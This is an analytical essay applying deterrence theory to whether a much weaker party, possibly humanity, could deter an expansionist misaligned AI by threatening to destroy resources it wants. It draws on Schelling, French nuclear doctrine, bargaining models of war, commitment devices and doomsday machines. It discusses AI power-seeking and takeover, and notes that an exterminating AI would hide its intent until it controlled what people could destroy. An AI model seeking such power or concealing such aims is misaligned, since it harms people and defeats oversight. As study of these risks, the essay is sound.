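# Can a far weaker party deter a superior expansionist agent by threatening to destroy value?

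## The question and its terms

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to do worse by taking it than by refraining. Most writing on the subject concerns states that could put up a fight. A far weaker party has a harder problem, because it would lose any war and often the most it can threaten is to destroy or carry off what the winner wants. Small countries have long faced this problem. Some AI researchers think humanity could face it too, against an AI system that tries to take control of the world's resources.

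Suppose a small country has one thing its large neighbor wants, a factory that makes turbine blades. Both governments know the neighbor's army could reach it in two days. The factory's owner has packed explosives under the machines and has let the neighbor know. She has two other ways to make an invasion not worth it. She can arrange for losses elsewhere, for instance by having saboteurs ready to wreck the neighbor's power stations. Or she can ship out the engineers, the drawings and the lighter machines, leaving a mostly empty shed.

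These actions would hurt the neighbor in different ways. Blowing up the factory would take away what the neighbor hoped to gain by invading, but little more. Its only other losses would be the resources it used to invade and any trade in turbine blades it used to have. The harm from wrecking power stations has no such limit. Leaving by ship would deprive the neighbor only of what fits aboard, but the owner would still have her engineers and drawings, which is some reason to believe she would really leave.

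The *prize* is what the neighbor would gain from a conquest that destroyed nothing. Strategists use *punishment* for a threat to impose losses on the attacker beyond the prize itself, as the saboteurs would. *Denial* is their term for a threat to keep the attacker from gaining the prize, by defending it, removing it or destroying it. The explosives and the ship are both denial.

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished punishment from denial in a Princeton monograph of 1959, and his *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) tried to bring deterrence and defense into one theory. According to Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder used denial to mean the ability to stop an enemy from taking territory, and punishment to mean mainly nuclear retaliation. But denial doesn't logically require soldiers, and a threat to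 blow up one's own factories can also count. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about strategy, describes denial as an effort to make the target "indigestible" and so to lower the benefits of aggression, which destroying the factories would largely do. The threat also counts as denial under the test in Mueller (2018), *Conventional Deterrence Redux*, by which denial threatens the attacker with frustration or disappointment and punishment threatens pain or loss.

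Snyder conceded that nobody can make the distinction absolutely sharp. For example, if the neighbor had been buying turbine blades from the factory for years, blowing it up would also take away something the neighbor already had, and to that extent the threat would be punishment. The distinction is still worth keeping, because Snyder thought the two kinds of threat differed in how believable they were. In the comparison that Yamashita takes from the 1959 monograph, punishment does great damage but the threatener will probably hesitate to inflict it, while denial does less damage and is much more likely to happen. This ranking may not carry over to demolition, because a defender who fights for a factory is trying to keep it, while one who blows it up has to give up on keeping it and may hesitate at the last minute.

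*Scorched earth* is the practice of destroying one's own resources so that an invader cannot use them. An army that burns crops as it retreats is doing this whether or not anyone threatened it beforehand, which raises a second distinction, between deterring an attack and winning a war that has already begun. According to Snyder, deterrence works on the enemy's intentions, while defense works on the enemy's capability. Once the neighbor's tanks cross the border, deterrence has failed. Blowing up the factory then won't make the invader turn back, though it might still deprive the invader of turbine blades for the rest of the war.

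The economist Thomas Schelling makes the same point about nuclear retaliation in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A hundred million deaths, he says, would do nothing to stop a Soviet attack already under way. The threat can only work before the attack, and if it succeeds nobody carries it out. This makes the historical evidence hard to interpret. Burned fields are easy to find in the record, but any threat to burn them had failed. An intact factory is also weak evidence that a threat worked, since, as Mueller points out, states mostly leave their neighbors alone even when no one is trying very hard to deter them.

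### How weak is "far weaker"?

"Far weaker" here means that the stronger side would win any fight. The open question is how much it would lose in the fight and how much of what it wanted would survive.

Schelling observed that pure violence is most conspicuous between unequal countries, where nobody doubts how a battle would end. In most of his examples the stronger side uses it, as when Hitler threatened Austria or General Sheridan attacked the Cheyenne in their winter camps in 1868. Among the exceptions are the Jews in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and fear to influence Britain's decision to stay or go. For most of history, however, the losing side could not hurt the winners in the same way, because an army had to break through the opposing army before it could reach anything behind it. Schelling thought that nuclear weapons had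 changed this by letting a country devastate an enemy it had not beaten.

That limit does not apply to a prize inside the weaker party's own territory. The factory owner can reach her own basement without getting past an army. Destruction also tends to take little effort. Schelling's original preface, which the blog Isegoria reproduced in *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), gives the example of a house that takes several man-years to build and that a delinquent with a box of matches can burn down in an hour.

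Certain defeat doesn't by itself rule out deterrence. Mueller gives the example of the smaller nuclear powers of the Cold War. Britain and France could not credibly threaten to destroy the Soviet Union, but they could threaten Moscow and hope that Soviet leaders would not trade their capital for London or Paris. Charles de Gaulle called this the ability to tear off an attacker's arm. Mueller also cites the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who found that modern states usually start wars only when they see a way to win quickly and with fairly low losses.

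That finding is less comforting for a far weaker party than it first looks, because an overwhelmingly superior attacker usually does see a way to win quickly and with few losses. The weaker party can still affect how much the victory would be worth, so threats to destroy what the attacker wants matter more for it than for a middling power with a decent army.

### Why an AI might want the factory

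An AI could want other people's resources without being hostile or greedy. Almost any large goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computers, so agents with very different goals have reason to acquire the same things. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known advocates are the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's usual example is an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. It has no hostility toward people, but it could use the matter in the ground they live on to make more paperclips.

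Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the idea into a small mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. An agent spreads its resources over them, acts in each, and tries to bring about the final state it values most, where the total value is a sum over regions:

$$U = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$. The agent is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. In this model, being indifferent to the region where humans live does not give the agent a reason to leave it alone. Suppose some plan for that region eventually returns the resources it uses, as solar panels return the energy that went into making them, and also produces extra resources. Adding this plan to whatever the agent is doing elsewhere never lowers $U$, and it raises $U$ whenever the agent can use the extra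 resources. A region is not necessarily safe if the agent does care about its state, either.

In the same framework, the agent trades with others only so long as trade yields more than taking their resources by force. The paper rightly presents this as a warning, but the same condition could also make deterrence possible, because a credible threat to destroy the resources lowers what force would yield. The model can't show whether an agent would actually respond that way, because it contains only one agent and a set of regions that react mechanically, with no opponent who makes threats.

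An *expansionist agent* is one whose goals are served by controlling ever more resources. Philosophers disagree about how likely advanced AI systems are to be like this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would help with many of his own goals too, he says, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument from the usefulness of power to catastrophe has to show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

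Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He asks what an agent would do if its goals were drawn at random, with no outcome favored in advance, and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He also finds that the claim often predicts little, because we frequently can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The claim predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Unfortunately, that is the situation here, where one side is vastly stronger than everyone else.

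A *misaligned AI* is one whose goals conflict with those of the people affected by it. Thorstad compares several definitions, some based on the system's goals and others on its behavior, and notes that on a loose reading almost any system would qualify, even an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea. Misalignment that mild doesn't call for a deterrent. An expansionist AI also need not be misaligned, since it might gather resources on behalf of people who are glad to have it do so. The hard case is an agent that is both expansionist and so badly misaligned that it would take what people need if doing so served its goals. Thorstad's doubts are about how probable such an agent is, not about what people could do if they met one.

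A separate literature is about using threats to stop states from building dangerous AI in the first place. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival powers deter one another's bids for AI dominance by standing ready to sabotage the projects. That problem differs from the one in this report because the party to be deterred is a government, and the threat is against an AI project that its rivals can still disable.

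### Five conditions

In *Grand Strategy*, a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, McCallion (2025) writes that deterrence requires the adversary to perceive both the capability and the will to carry out the threat, and to have an implicit assurance that it will not suffer if it refrains. For a far weaker party facing an expansionist agent, it helps to divide these requirements further into five conditions.

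1. There is enough to destroy. The weaker party has to be able to ruin, remove or inflict so much that the attacker would do worse by attacking than by holding back.

2. The weaker party would carry out the threat. Blowing up your own factory hurts, but this need not be fatal to the threat. As Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, remarks, it may not matter much how badly the act would hurt the threatener, provided the target believes it will happen. Getting the target to believe it may take a commitment, meaning a step taken in advance that binds a party to an action it might later prefer to avoid.

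3. The trigger survives attack. A stronger party can try a disarming strike, which removes the means of carrying out the threat before anyone uses them. Schelling's comparison is with two gunfighters, each perfectly able to kill the other; usually only the slower one dies.

4. The target responds to threats. A threat of damage is useless against an unmanned vehicle, to borrow another of Schelling's examples. He requires a victim that can feel pain *or* has something to lose, and an AI with goals would seem to meet the second requirement whether or not it feels anything. It might still refuse to give in to threats as a matter of policy.

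5. The target gains something from restraint, that is, from choosing not to attack. Mueller stresses that war has to look worse than the alternative, and it isn't enough for war to look bad. Japan's leaders went to war with the United States and Britain in 1941 because they could not bear the prospect of calling off their war in China. An agent that gets nothing from peace has little to lose by gambling on conquest.

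Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. If the owner shows the neighbor exactly where the charges are, her threat becomes easier to believe, but the charges become easier to disarm. She could wire them to go off automatically so that the threat doesn't depend on her nerve. But then they might go off by accident even if the neighbor stays at home and buys turbine blades peacefully, which makes peace a little less attractive to it.

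## How much a weak party must be able to destroy

In the 1950s France began building a nuclear force that was bound to stay far smaller than the Soviet Union's, so its strategists had to ask how much damage would be enough. The best-known answer came from Pierre Gallois, an air force officer who briefed Charles de Gaulle on nuclear strategy in 1956. Gallois argued that a weak country can deter a strong one with far fewer bombs if it can do more damage than conquering it would be worth to the attacker. This is *proportional deterrence*, and the French called the general idea *dissuasion du faible au fort*, deterrence of the strong by the weak. *French Nuclear Forces* (Hyland 1985) describes it as comparing the value of the conquest to the strong state with the value of what the weak state can destroy. Gallois liked to make this comparison in cities, saying that even on the most pessimistic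 assumptions French bombers could destroy ten Russian cities, and that France was not worth that many.

If the threatened damage only has to exceed the value of the prize, defending a smaller prize takes a smaller force. Air & Space Forces Magazine made this argument in an article written as the first French nuclear bombers entered service. It suggested that the Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry to annihilate the United States, but would hardly accept such losses to be rid of France. A country smaller than France could deter an attack with less. Gallois thought that if Hungary had been able to inflict "three Hiroshimas" on the Soviet Union in November 1956, Moscow would probably have negotiated instead of occupying the country.

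De Gaulle adopted the doctrine, declaring in 1963 that deterrence was "proportional to the stake", according to Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine*. French leaders soon wanted a margin above that, and by 1964 de Gaulle was talking about risks out of all proportion to the benefit of conquering France. President Emmanuel Macron moved further from proportionality in March 2026, when he announced the first increase in France's warhead stockpile since 1992. Fried points out that Macron left out the usual phrase about "unacceptable damage" and said that any state France struck would not recover. Taken literally, that standard doesn't depend on what France is worth to anyone.

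### Objections to the French doctrine

France's early force fell well short of its own doctrine. In *Unfit for purpose*, Pelopidas and Philippe examined French, British, American and Soviet documents on the years before 1974. De Gaulle's private estimates of how many Russians France had to be able to kill ranged from about 30 million to 60 million. Each of his Mirage IV bombers could have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a city like Kiev. Even if all 36 front-line bombers had got through to separate cities, they would have killed fewer than five million people. They would not have got through, and Pelopidas and Philippe calculate that they couldn't have reached Moscow even with refueling in the air. British intelligence judged in 1972 that a surprise Soviet attack would very probably destroy all 18 of France's land-based missiles and most likely the bombers too. Soviet leaders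 apparently thought that a French strike would be suicidal for France. When President Georges Pompidou visited their missile command in 1970, Leonid Brezhnev invited him to turn a launch key and then told him that he had just destroyed France.

This counts against the French force more than against the doctrine, because a country can have the right standard and fail to meet it. The fact that nobody invaded France doesn't help settle the matter, because France was also allied with the United States.

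A more basic difficulty is that the weak country has to know how much a would-be conqueror values it. Gallois's example of Hungary shows how hard this can be. Hungary's farms and factories were a small part of what concerned Soviet leaders in 1956, since a successful revolt there might have spread to the rest of Eastern Europe. Perhaps they would not have given up three cities to prevent that, but anyone who had calculated the required force from Hungary's national income would have got the wrong answer. Conquerors also want places for reasons that are hard to measure, such as a shrine or an old territorial claim, and some would take the place even if it were in ruins.

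A weak party that acquires the means to do great harm also gives its neighbor a new reason to attack, and it must be able to deter that attack as well. In the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet missiles made Cuba a more attractive target than it had been without them. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited the crisis as proof that a small nuclear force commands respect, since the United States had gone to the brink of war over a few missiles, but it is at least as good an example of such a force giving a stronger party a reason to attack.

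### A condition for deterrence

All of this can go into one inequality. Suppose the stronger side would certainly win, and let

- $V$ be the prize;
- $S$ be the extra security it would gain from removing the weaker party;
- $k$ be the cost of the fighting;
- $q$ be the probability that the threatened destruction actually happens if it attacks;
- $L$ be the loss that this destruction would cause it, including any part of the prize that is lost;
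- $B$ be what it gains from restraint, for example through trade.

If the stronger side attacks, it gets the prize and the security, pays for the fighting, and loses $L$ with probability $q$. On average this comes to $V + S - k - qL$. If it holds back, it gets $B$. So it does at least as well by holding back when

$$B \ge V + S - k - qL$$

Solving for $q$ gives the lowest probability of destruction that will deter:

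$$q \ge \frac{V + S - k - B}{L}$$

The inequality assumes that the attacker cares only about its average result and knows all the numbers. An attacker that disliked risk would give in at a lower $q$. The inequality also leaves out the risk of an accidental explosion in peacetime, which would lower $B$.

Say the turbine-blade factory is worth 100 to the large neighbor, buying blades peacefully is worth 20, and invading would cost 5. With no threat, the neighbor would gain 95 by invading, 75 more than it gains from peace. How likely destruction must be to deter the neighbor depends on how much the owner can destroy and how dangerous the neighbor thinks she is.

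| What the threat would destroy | $S$ | $L$ | Lowest $q$ that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the factory | 0 | 100 | 0.75 |
| The factory and much else | 0 | 1,000 | 0.075 |
| Only the factory | 50 | 100 | None |
| The factory and much else | 50 | 1,000 | 0.125 |

If the weak party can destroy ten times as much, her threat needs to be only a tenth as likely to be carried out. Gallois was confident in a small force for this reason. He conceded that a weak country might well lose its nerve, but he thought the penalty was so terrible that even a small chance of it would be enough to deter an attacker. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave a rougher formula, in which credibility is the weak side's military means multiplied by its will to resist, so the threat is worthless if either is zero. The same is true of the product $qL$. But a large $L$ does not help if the attacker can reduce $q$ to almost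 nothing by striking first, and Pelopidas and Philippe note that Gallois required the force to survive such a strike.

No probability works in the third row because the formula gives a threshold of 1.25. Even if the charges were certain to go off, the neighbor would lose the factory and lose 5 in the invasion, but still gain 50 in security. It would end up with 45, compared with 20 from peace.

### Why burning only the prize is the weaker threat

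If the owner can destroy the prize and nothing else, then $L = V$. Suppose also that the destruction is certain, so that $q = 1$. The prize then drops out of the inequality, leaving

$$B + k \ge S$$

Proportional deterrence requires damage greater than the value of the prize, but destroying the prize can only do damage equal to that value. The attacker's gains from peace and losses from fighting make up the difference. If the attacker gains nothing from peace, loses nothing by invading, and sees any advantage in getting rid of the owner, even a perfectly reliable threat to destroy the prize won't stop it.

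A demolition threat that is less than certain has another weakness. With $L = V$, the lowest probability that deters is

$$q = 1 - \frac{B + k - S}{V}$$

which gets closer to 1 as the prize becomes more valuable. At $V = 100$ and $S = 0$ the owner needs a probability of 0.75, as in the table. If the factory were worth 1,000 to the neighbor and nothing else changed, she would need 0.975. It's tempting to think that having something very valuable to burn puts her in a stronger position. In fact it makes things harder, because any chance that the charges will fail is now a chance at a much larger gain. She can't compensate by buying more explosives, either, since she can only blow up the factory once. The saboteurs waiting near the neighbor's power stations don't have this problem, as there are always more power stations.

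Punishment isn't always the better choice for a weak party. Saboteurs are frightening in peacetime too, so hiring them may raise $S$, and the neighbor may doubt that she would give the order. In the table, moving from $L = 100$ to $L = 1{,}000$ is a bad trade if it cuts $q$ by more than a factor of ten. But a threat to destroy only the prize can deter the neighbor only if he has very little doubt that it will be carried out.

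She could also make peace more valuable. In the third row of the table, a threat of demolition that was certain to be carried out would deter the neighbor if $B$ rose from 20 to 45, and she might manage this by selling the neighbor her blades more cheaply. The threat would then only have to make conquest a bit worse than a deal she can afford.

A similar condition appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. For comparison, the paper works out when a nuclear first strike would pay. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and $I$ a cost that the attacker pays either way. The smallest prize that justifies the strike is

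$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

This is the same inequality with $B$ and $S$ set to zero, $I$ as the cost of fighting and $1 - \pi$ as $q$. The loss is $V + D$, because in the paper a failed strike brings retaliation and also forfeits the prize. The prize needed to justify a strike rises linearly with $D$ and is very sensitive to $\pi$. With $I = 5$ and $D = 1{,}000$, an attacker that is 90 percent sure of disarming its enemy would strike only for a prize above about 117, while one that is 99 percent sure would strike for anything above about 15. The paper assumes that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the loser in every domain and face no retaliation, so it argues that this kind of deterrence fails in the AGI race.

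### Bargaining over the pot

When the weak party threatens to destroy something less valuable, a standoff becomes a negotiation. The *bargaining model of war*, usually credited to a 1995 article by James Fearon, is a standard way for political scientists to analyze this. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies it to conflict between people and AI systems.

Two sides want the same pot of resources, whose total size is 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, but the war destroys a share $d$ of it. The stronger side wins with probability $p$, so it can expect $p(1-d)$ from war, and the weaker side can expect $(1-p)(1-d)$. Each will accept any peaceful division that gives it at least that much. If $x$ is the stronger side's share under a deal, both prefer the deal to war when

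$$p(1-d) \le x \le 1 - (1-p)(1-d)$$

This is the *bargaining range*. Goldstein writes the upper limit as $(1-p)(1-d)$, but that is the share the weaker side expects from war. The stronger side can get up to everything else, so the limit should be $1-(1-p)(1-d)$. This agrees with Fearon's version, in which the two sides' costs of war are $c_A$ and $c_B$ and the range runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. In a war that destroys a share $d$, the stronger side loses $pd$ on average and the weaker side loses $(1-p)d$. Using these losses as the costs in Fearon's range gives the limits above.

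The range is exactly $d$ wide because peace saves the value that war would destroy, and the two sides bargain over how to divide that saving. If war destroyed nothing, only one division would be acceptable to both sides, and neither would be better off than if they fought.

Now suppose the stronger side is almost sure to win, with $p = 0.99$. If war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the stronger side will settle for any share above 79.2 percent, so the weaker side could get as much as 20.8 percent. If war would destroy only a thousandth, the stronger side will insist on at least 98.9 percent, so the weaker side could get at most about 1.1 percent. In both cases, the weaker side's chance of winning adds only one percentage point to the most it can get. The other 19.8 points in the first case come from the destruction war would cause. When the weaker side is certain to lose, it can get at most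 $d$, the share that war would destroy.

That is a ceiling, and the weaker side may get far less. In the first example, it would also prefer a share of 0.8 percent to fighting. Where the parties settle within the range depends on factors such as who can wait longer and who makes the last offer, and a vastly superior opponent is unlikely to be at a disadvantage in these. A large $d$ widens the range without determining where they settle. It also hurts the weaker side if war does come, because the destruction lowers what that side can expect from fighting.

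In the model, the two sides avoid war as long as they agree about $p$ and $d$ and can trust each other to keep the deal. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would meet either condition, even leaving aside shifts in power that could undo a deal later. AI capabilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and people may find it hard to believe that a machine could beat them. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.99 while people put it at 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the AI will demand at least 79.2 percent and people will offer at most 68 percent, so there is no division that both prefer to war.

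Disagreement about $d$ could be just as dangerous to a party that relies on threats of destruction. That party has a reason to exaggerate how much it could destroy, and its opponent knows this. So even if it truthfully says it can destroy a fifth of the pot, and holds out for a tenth, its opponent may believe it could destroy only a thousandth and go to war.

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to a vastly stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows.

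He is probably right about the cost of fighting. The formula still works for an anthill, but the ants' share is almost nothing. Besides being weak, the ants have nothing that the walker wants. If they lived on top of a winning lottery ticket and could chew it up before he reached it, he would have reason to step carefully, even though he could crush them at no cost to himself. An enormous gap in power makes $k$ small, but it makes $d$ small only if the stronger side can protect the prize from the weaker one.

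### Would a rational AI prefer to settle?

Matthew Barnett, of the AI training company Mechanize, thinks a misaligned AI would probably compromise with humans. He starts from the bargaining model, in which war harms both sides, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer. Rational parties fight only when they misjudge each other's strength, can't commit to a deal, or are fighting over something that can't be divided. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and a misaligned AI. For instance, an AI could demonstrate its abilities, and land and energy are easy to divide. He concludes that even an AI that cared nothing for people, and could wipe them out at some loss to itself, would do better to trade and compromise.

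Barnett doesn't regard this as guaranteed. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent, if transformative AI arrives this century. He has also suggested that people might do well on a very small share of total resources. In a 2024 essay, he argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites that essay as the case for the other side.

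The main reply is that Barnett could be right that there would be a settlement, but people could still lose most of what they have now. In any negotiation, neither side will accept less than it could have by walking away. If the AI's alternative is to exterminate humanity and take everything, it will never leave people more than it would lose by exterminating them. The same limit follows from the bargaining range, because when $p$ is close to 1, the weaker side's share can't be much more than the share that war would destroy.

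Housing eight billion people at the density of Bangladesh, one of the most crowded countries in the world, with about 1,300 people per square kilometer, would take about six million square kilometers, or 4 percent of the world's land. Farming alone now takes up about a third of the world's land. People could eventually live on less, but they can't cut their needs to a few hundredths of a percent before an AI might become dominant. If the AI would lose less by killing everyone than it would gain from the resources people need, then people can't bargain for enough to keep everyone alive at a decent standard of living unless they can add to the AI's losses by destroying things.

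Mohseni arrives at the same limit in a formal model. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and no longer needs anything from them. Let $x_h$ be the share of resources that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. Let $\gamma$ be the loss they can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. A deal that the AI prefers to conflict and that leaves people better off than before AI exists only if

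$$\gamma > x_h$$

Even then the AI may be able to bargain for terms that leave people much worse off than before, since they will accept anything better than the conflict. Mohseni adds that $\gamma$ should shrink over time. A loss that is serious for today's economy would be trivial for an AI that produces a million times as much.

But $x_h$ may shrink as well, and this possibility is the strongest support for Barnett's side of the argument. In the functional form Mohseni uses for calculations, people who become $s$ times as productive with a given amount of resources need a share of only $1/s$ to be as well off as before. If AI made human-held resources 20 times as productive, people would need 5 percent. They would need a 10,000-fold improvement to be content with 0.01 percent. Mohseni doubts that the share can keep shrinking indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and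 technology reduces the amounts they need only up to a point.

Whether $\gamma$ must shrink also depends on what people can destroy. If they can do a fixed amount of harm, that harm becomes negligible as the AI's output grows. But if they can ruin a fixed *fraction* of the resources the AI would otherwise use, the AI's loss grows with its ability to use them, so $\gamma$ stays the same. This is an advantage of burning the prize that the factory example didn't show, but it lasts only until the AI has large resources elsewhere.

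That makes timing important. An AI that wanted to spread through space would have a reason to hurry, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. Any delay at the start reduces the total resources it can ever collect. Critics of Barnett raise this as an objection. They argue that the AI will need the Earth's energy and materials early on to build its first power stations and spacecraft, so this is when it would lose the most by leaving resources to people. A share of the Earth that is tiny compared with a galaxy may be a large part of what the AI has in its first decade.

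The argument is a good one, but it applies to destruction as well. If delay is so expensive, then so is a war that wrecks the factories and power plants the AI was going to start with. The deterrence inequality can be rewritten with everything measured in years of delay. Suppose that leaving people what they need would slow the AI's expansion by $r$ years, that fighting them would slow it by $w$ years, and that the destruction they threaten would slow it by a further $D$ years, with probability $q$. Leaving security aside, the AI should hold back if

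$$r \le w + qD$$

If sparing people would delay the AI by one year, fighting them would take about a month, and rebuilding would take ten years, then a threat with a probability of around 9 percent is enough to deter it. If the AI could rebuild in a year, the threat would have to be more than 90 percent likely. If it could rebuild in six months, no such threat would work. The result depends on how long the AI would take to replace what people can destroy, compared with how long sparing them would delay it. The high value of an early start can't settle the matter by itself, because it multiplies both sides of this comparison equally.

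Both delays shrink once the AI has mines and power stations away from Earth. It then loses little by sparing people, and they have little to threaten it with. Its choice may then depend mostly on $S$, that is, on whether it sees any danger in letting them live.

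## Whether the threat would be carried out or disarmed

The deterrence inequality depends heavily on $q$, the probability that the threatened destruction happens if the stronger side attacks. That probability depends on what the weaker side would do once the attack had begun, when carrying out the threat could no longer prevent it.

A small game shows why this is a problem for the factory owner. The neighbor first decides whether to invade. If it does, the owner decides whether to surrender the factory or burn it.

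| Outcome | Neighbor gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbor holds back | 20 | 80 |
| It invades and she surrenders | 95 | 5 |
| It invades and she burns the factory | −5 | 0 |

As before, the prize is worth 100 to the neighbor, an invasion costs it 5, and peaceful trade is worth 20. The owner receives 5 for surrendering, which might be a small pension under the occupation.

Game theorists solve a game like this by *backward induction*, starting with the last decision and working back to the first. The owner decides last. She gets 5 by surrendering and 0 by burning, so she surrenders. The neighbor can foresee this, so it invades and gets 95 instead of the 20 it would get by staying at home. If the owner were unable to surrender, the neighbor would get −5 by invading, so it would stay at home. She would then get 80, which is 75 more than she gets when she can surrender.

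### When surrender is worth nothing

Suppose the neighbor intends to kill the owner whatever she does, so that surrender gives (95, 0) instead of (95, 5). Backward induction then doesn't settle whether she will burn the factory, because she gets 0 either way, and the slightest wish for revenge would be enough to make her burn it. The neighbor should hold back if it thinks she is at least 75 percent likely to do so. A party that faces extinction can therefore make a more believable threat than one that faces a poor but bearable life under occupation.

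A shrewd attacker would therefore leave the survivors something to lose. If the neighbor lets the owner keep 1, the payoffs from surrender become (94, 1), and the owner again prefers surrendering to burning. The neighbor gives up 1 to avoid the risk of ending up with −5. If a single technician holds the detonator, the neighbor may only have to make surrender worthwhile for him.

The offer has the same defect as the owner's threat, because the neighbor would rather have 95 than 94 once she has handed over the factory. If she sees this coming, the offer is worthless to her. But even a small chance that the neighbor will keep the promise makes surrender better for her than burning the factory. If she thinks there is one chance in ten that the neighbor will let her keep 5, surrender is worth 0.5 to her on average, while burning is still worth 0. An AI that planned to exterminate people would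 have a strong reason to hide this until it controlled whatever they could destroy.

### Giving up the choice

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argues that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of her own freedom. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who knows this has to expect a fight. Schelling also describes a man who wants to buy a house for \$16,000, although the seller knows it is worth \$20,000 to him. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit \$5,000 if he pays more than \$16,000. He would now be better off walking away than paying \$19,000, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

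The factory owner could similarly sign a contract to pay a third party 10 if she ever hands over the factory. Surrender would then be worth 5 − 10 = −5 to her, which is worse than burning it. If the neighbor can see the contract and believes it, the neighbor stays at home and she never pays.

Schelling saw that the other side can pay the third party to release her from such a contract. The neighbor does 100 better if she surrenders than if she burns the factory, so it can afford a generous offer. The third party gets nothing if she burns it, so he should accept even a small one. An occupying army can also declare the contract void. A commitment is safer if nobody can undo it by agreement, but she can't undo it either, even if she made it because of a false rumor that the neighbor was mobilizing.

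She could also give the detonator to someone who would rather see the factory in ruins than in the neighbor's hands. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes three kinds of agent who might take over retaliation: people with a strong desire to punish the offense, machines programmed to retaliate, and the threatener's own future self, if she can make herself willing to retaliate. But a fanatic given the detonator would have it in peacetime too, and he may blow up the factory over a border skirmish or decide that he should run it himself.

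Schelling suggested leaving part of the decision to chance. He says that threatening that one *may* act is normally useless, because the threatener is admitting to being still free not to. But the threat can work if the outcome really is partly outside the threatener's control. When the United States and the Soviet Union put their forces on alert in a crisis, the danger of a war that neither wanted went up. Soviet leaders could fear this even if they were sure that no American president would deliberately start a nuclear war over the issue at stake. Such a threat also remains credible after someone defies it without disaster, because escaping a risk once is little evidence that it is safe to take again.

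A threat that carries only a chance of disaster puts the threatener at less risk if it fails to deter. Schelling points out that if the chance is one in twenty, a threatener who has misjudged the opponent still has a 19-in-20 chance of escaping disaster. But a small chance deters only when the threatened loss is large. If the owner can destroy only the factory, she has to make its destruction 75 percent likely, which leaves little of the safety that Schelling's threat offers. His idea therefore suits threats of punishment much better than threats to destroy the prize.

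An opponent can also get around a fixed trigger with *salami tactics*, which the lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe as advancing by steps too small to activate the threat. The neighbor might occupy the factory's parking lot, which is too small a loss for the owner to blow up the factory, and take the warehouse a month later. Schelling's answer was a series of trip wires, each adding a little more risk of destruction, so that no single step is safe. The drawback is that the owner might lose everything over the parking lot.

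### Doomsday machines

The most extreme way to give up the choice is to let a machine make it. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine, buried deep underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. Its computer would set it off if sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Nobody could lose their nerve, so $q$ would be close to 1. Kahn thought the machine would be frightening and its threat hard to doubt, but he objected that people couldn't control it and that a failure would kill too many.

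To see how much the risk of an accident weakens deterrence, suppose the owner's threat could cost the neighbor 1,000, of which 900 is damage outside the factory. If there is a probability $a$ that everything goes off in peacetime, the neighbor's average payoff from holding back falls from 20 to

$$20(1-a) - 900a = 20 - 920a$$

and the lowest $q$ that deters rises from 0.075 to $0.075 + 0.92a$. An accident risk of 5 percent therefore raises the required probability from 7.5 percent to about 12 percent. The owner can probably live with that, if she can live with a 5 percent chance of losing her factory for nothing.

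The Soviet Union built a less drastic system, Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. It was meant to make retaliation possible even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. According to accounts that came out after the Cold War, the leadership would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the high command was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker would gain the authority to retaliate. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the missiles. Soviet planners considered but rejected a fully automatic version.

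Keeping the officers made an accident less likely, but it also meant that retaliation again depended on somebody's willingness to carry it out. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it can't have added much to deterrence. But it may have allowed leaders who saw an ambiguous warning on radar to wait, knowing they could still retaliate if the warning turned out to be real. Some strategists have suggested automatic demolition for Taiwan's chip plants, which would raise the same choice between a machine and an officer.

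### Can it be right to intend what it would be wrong to do?

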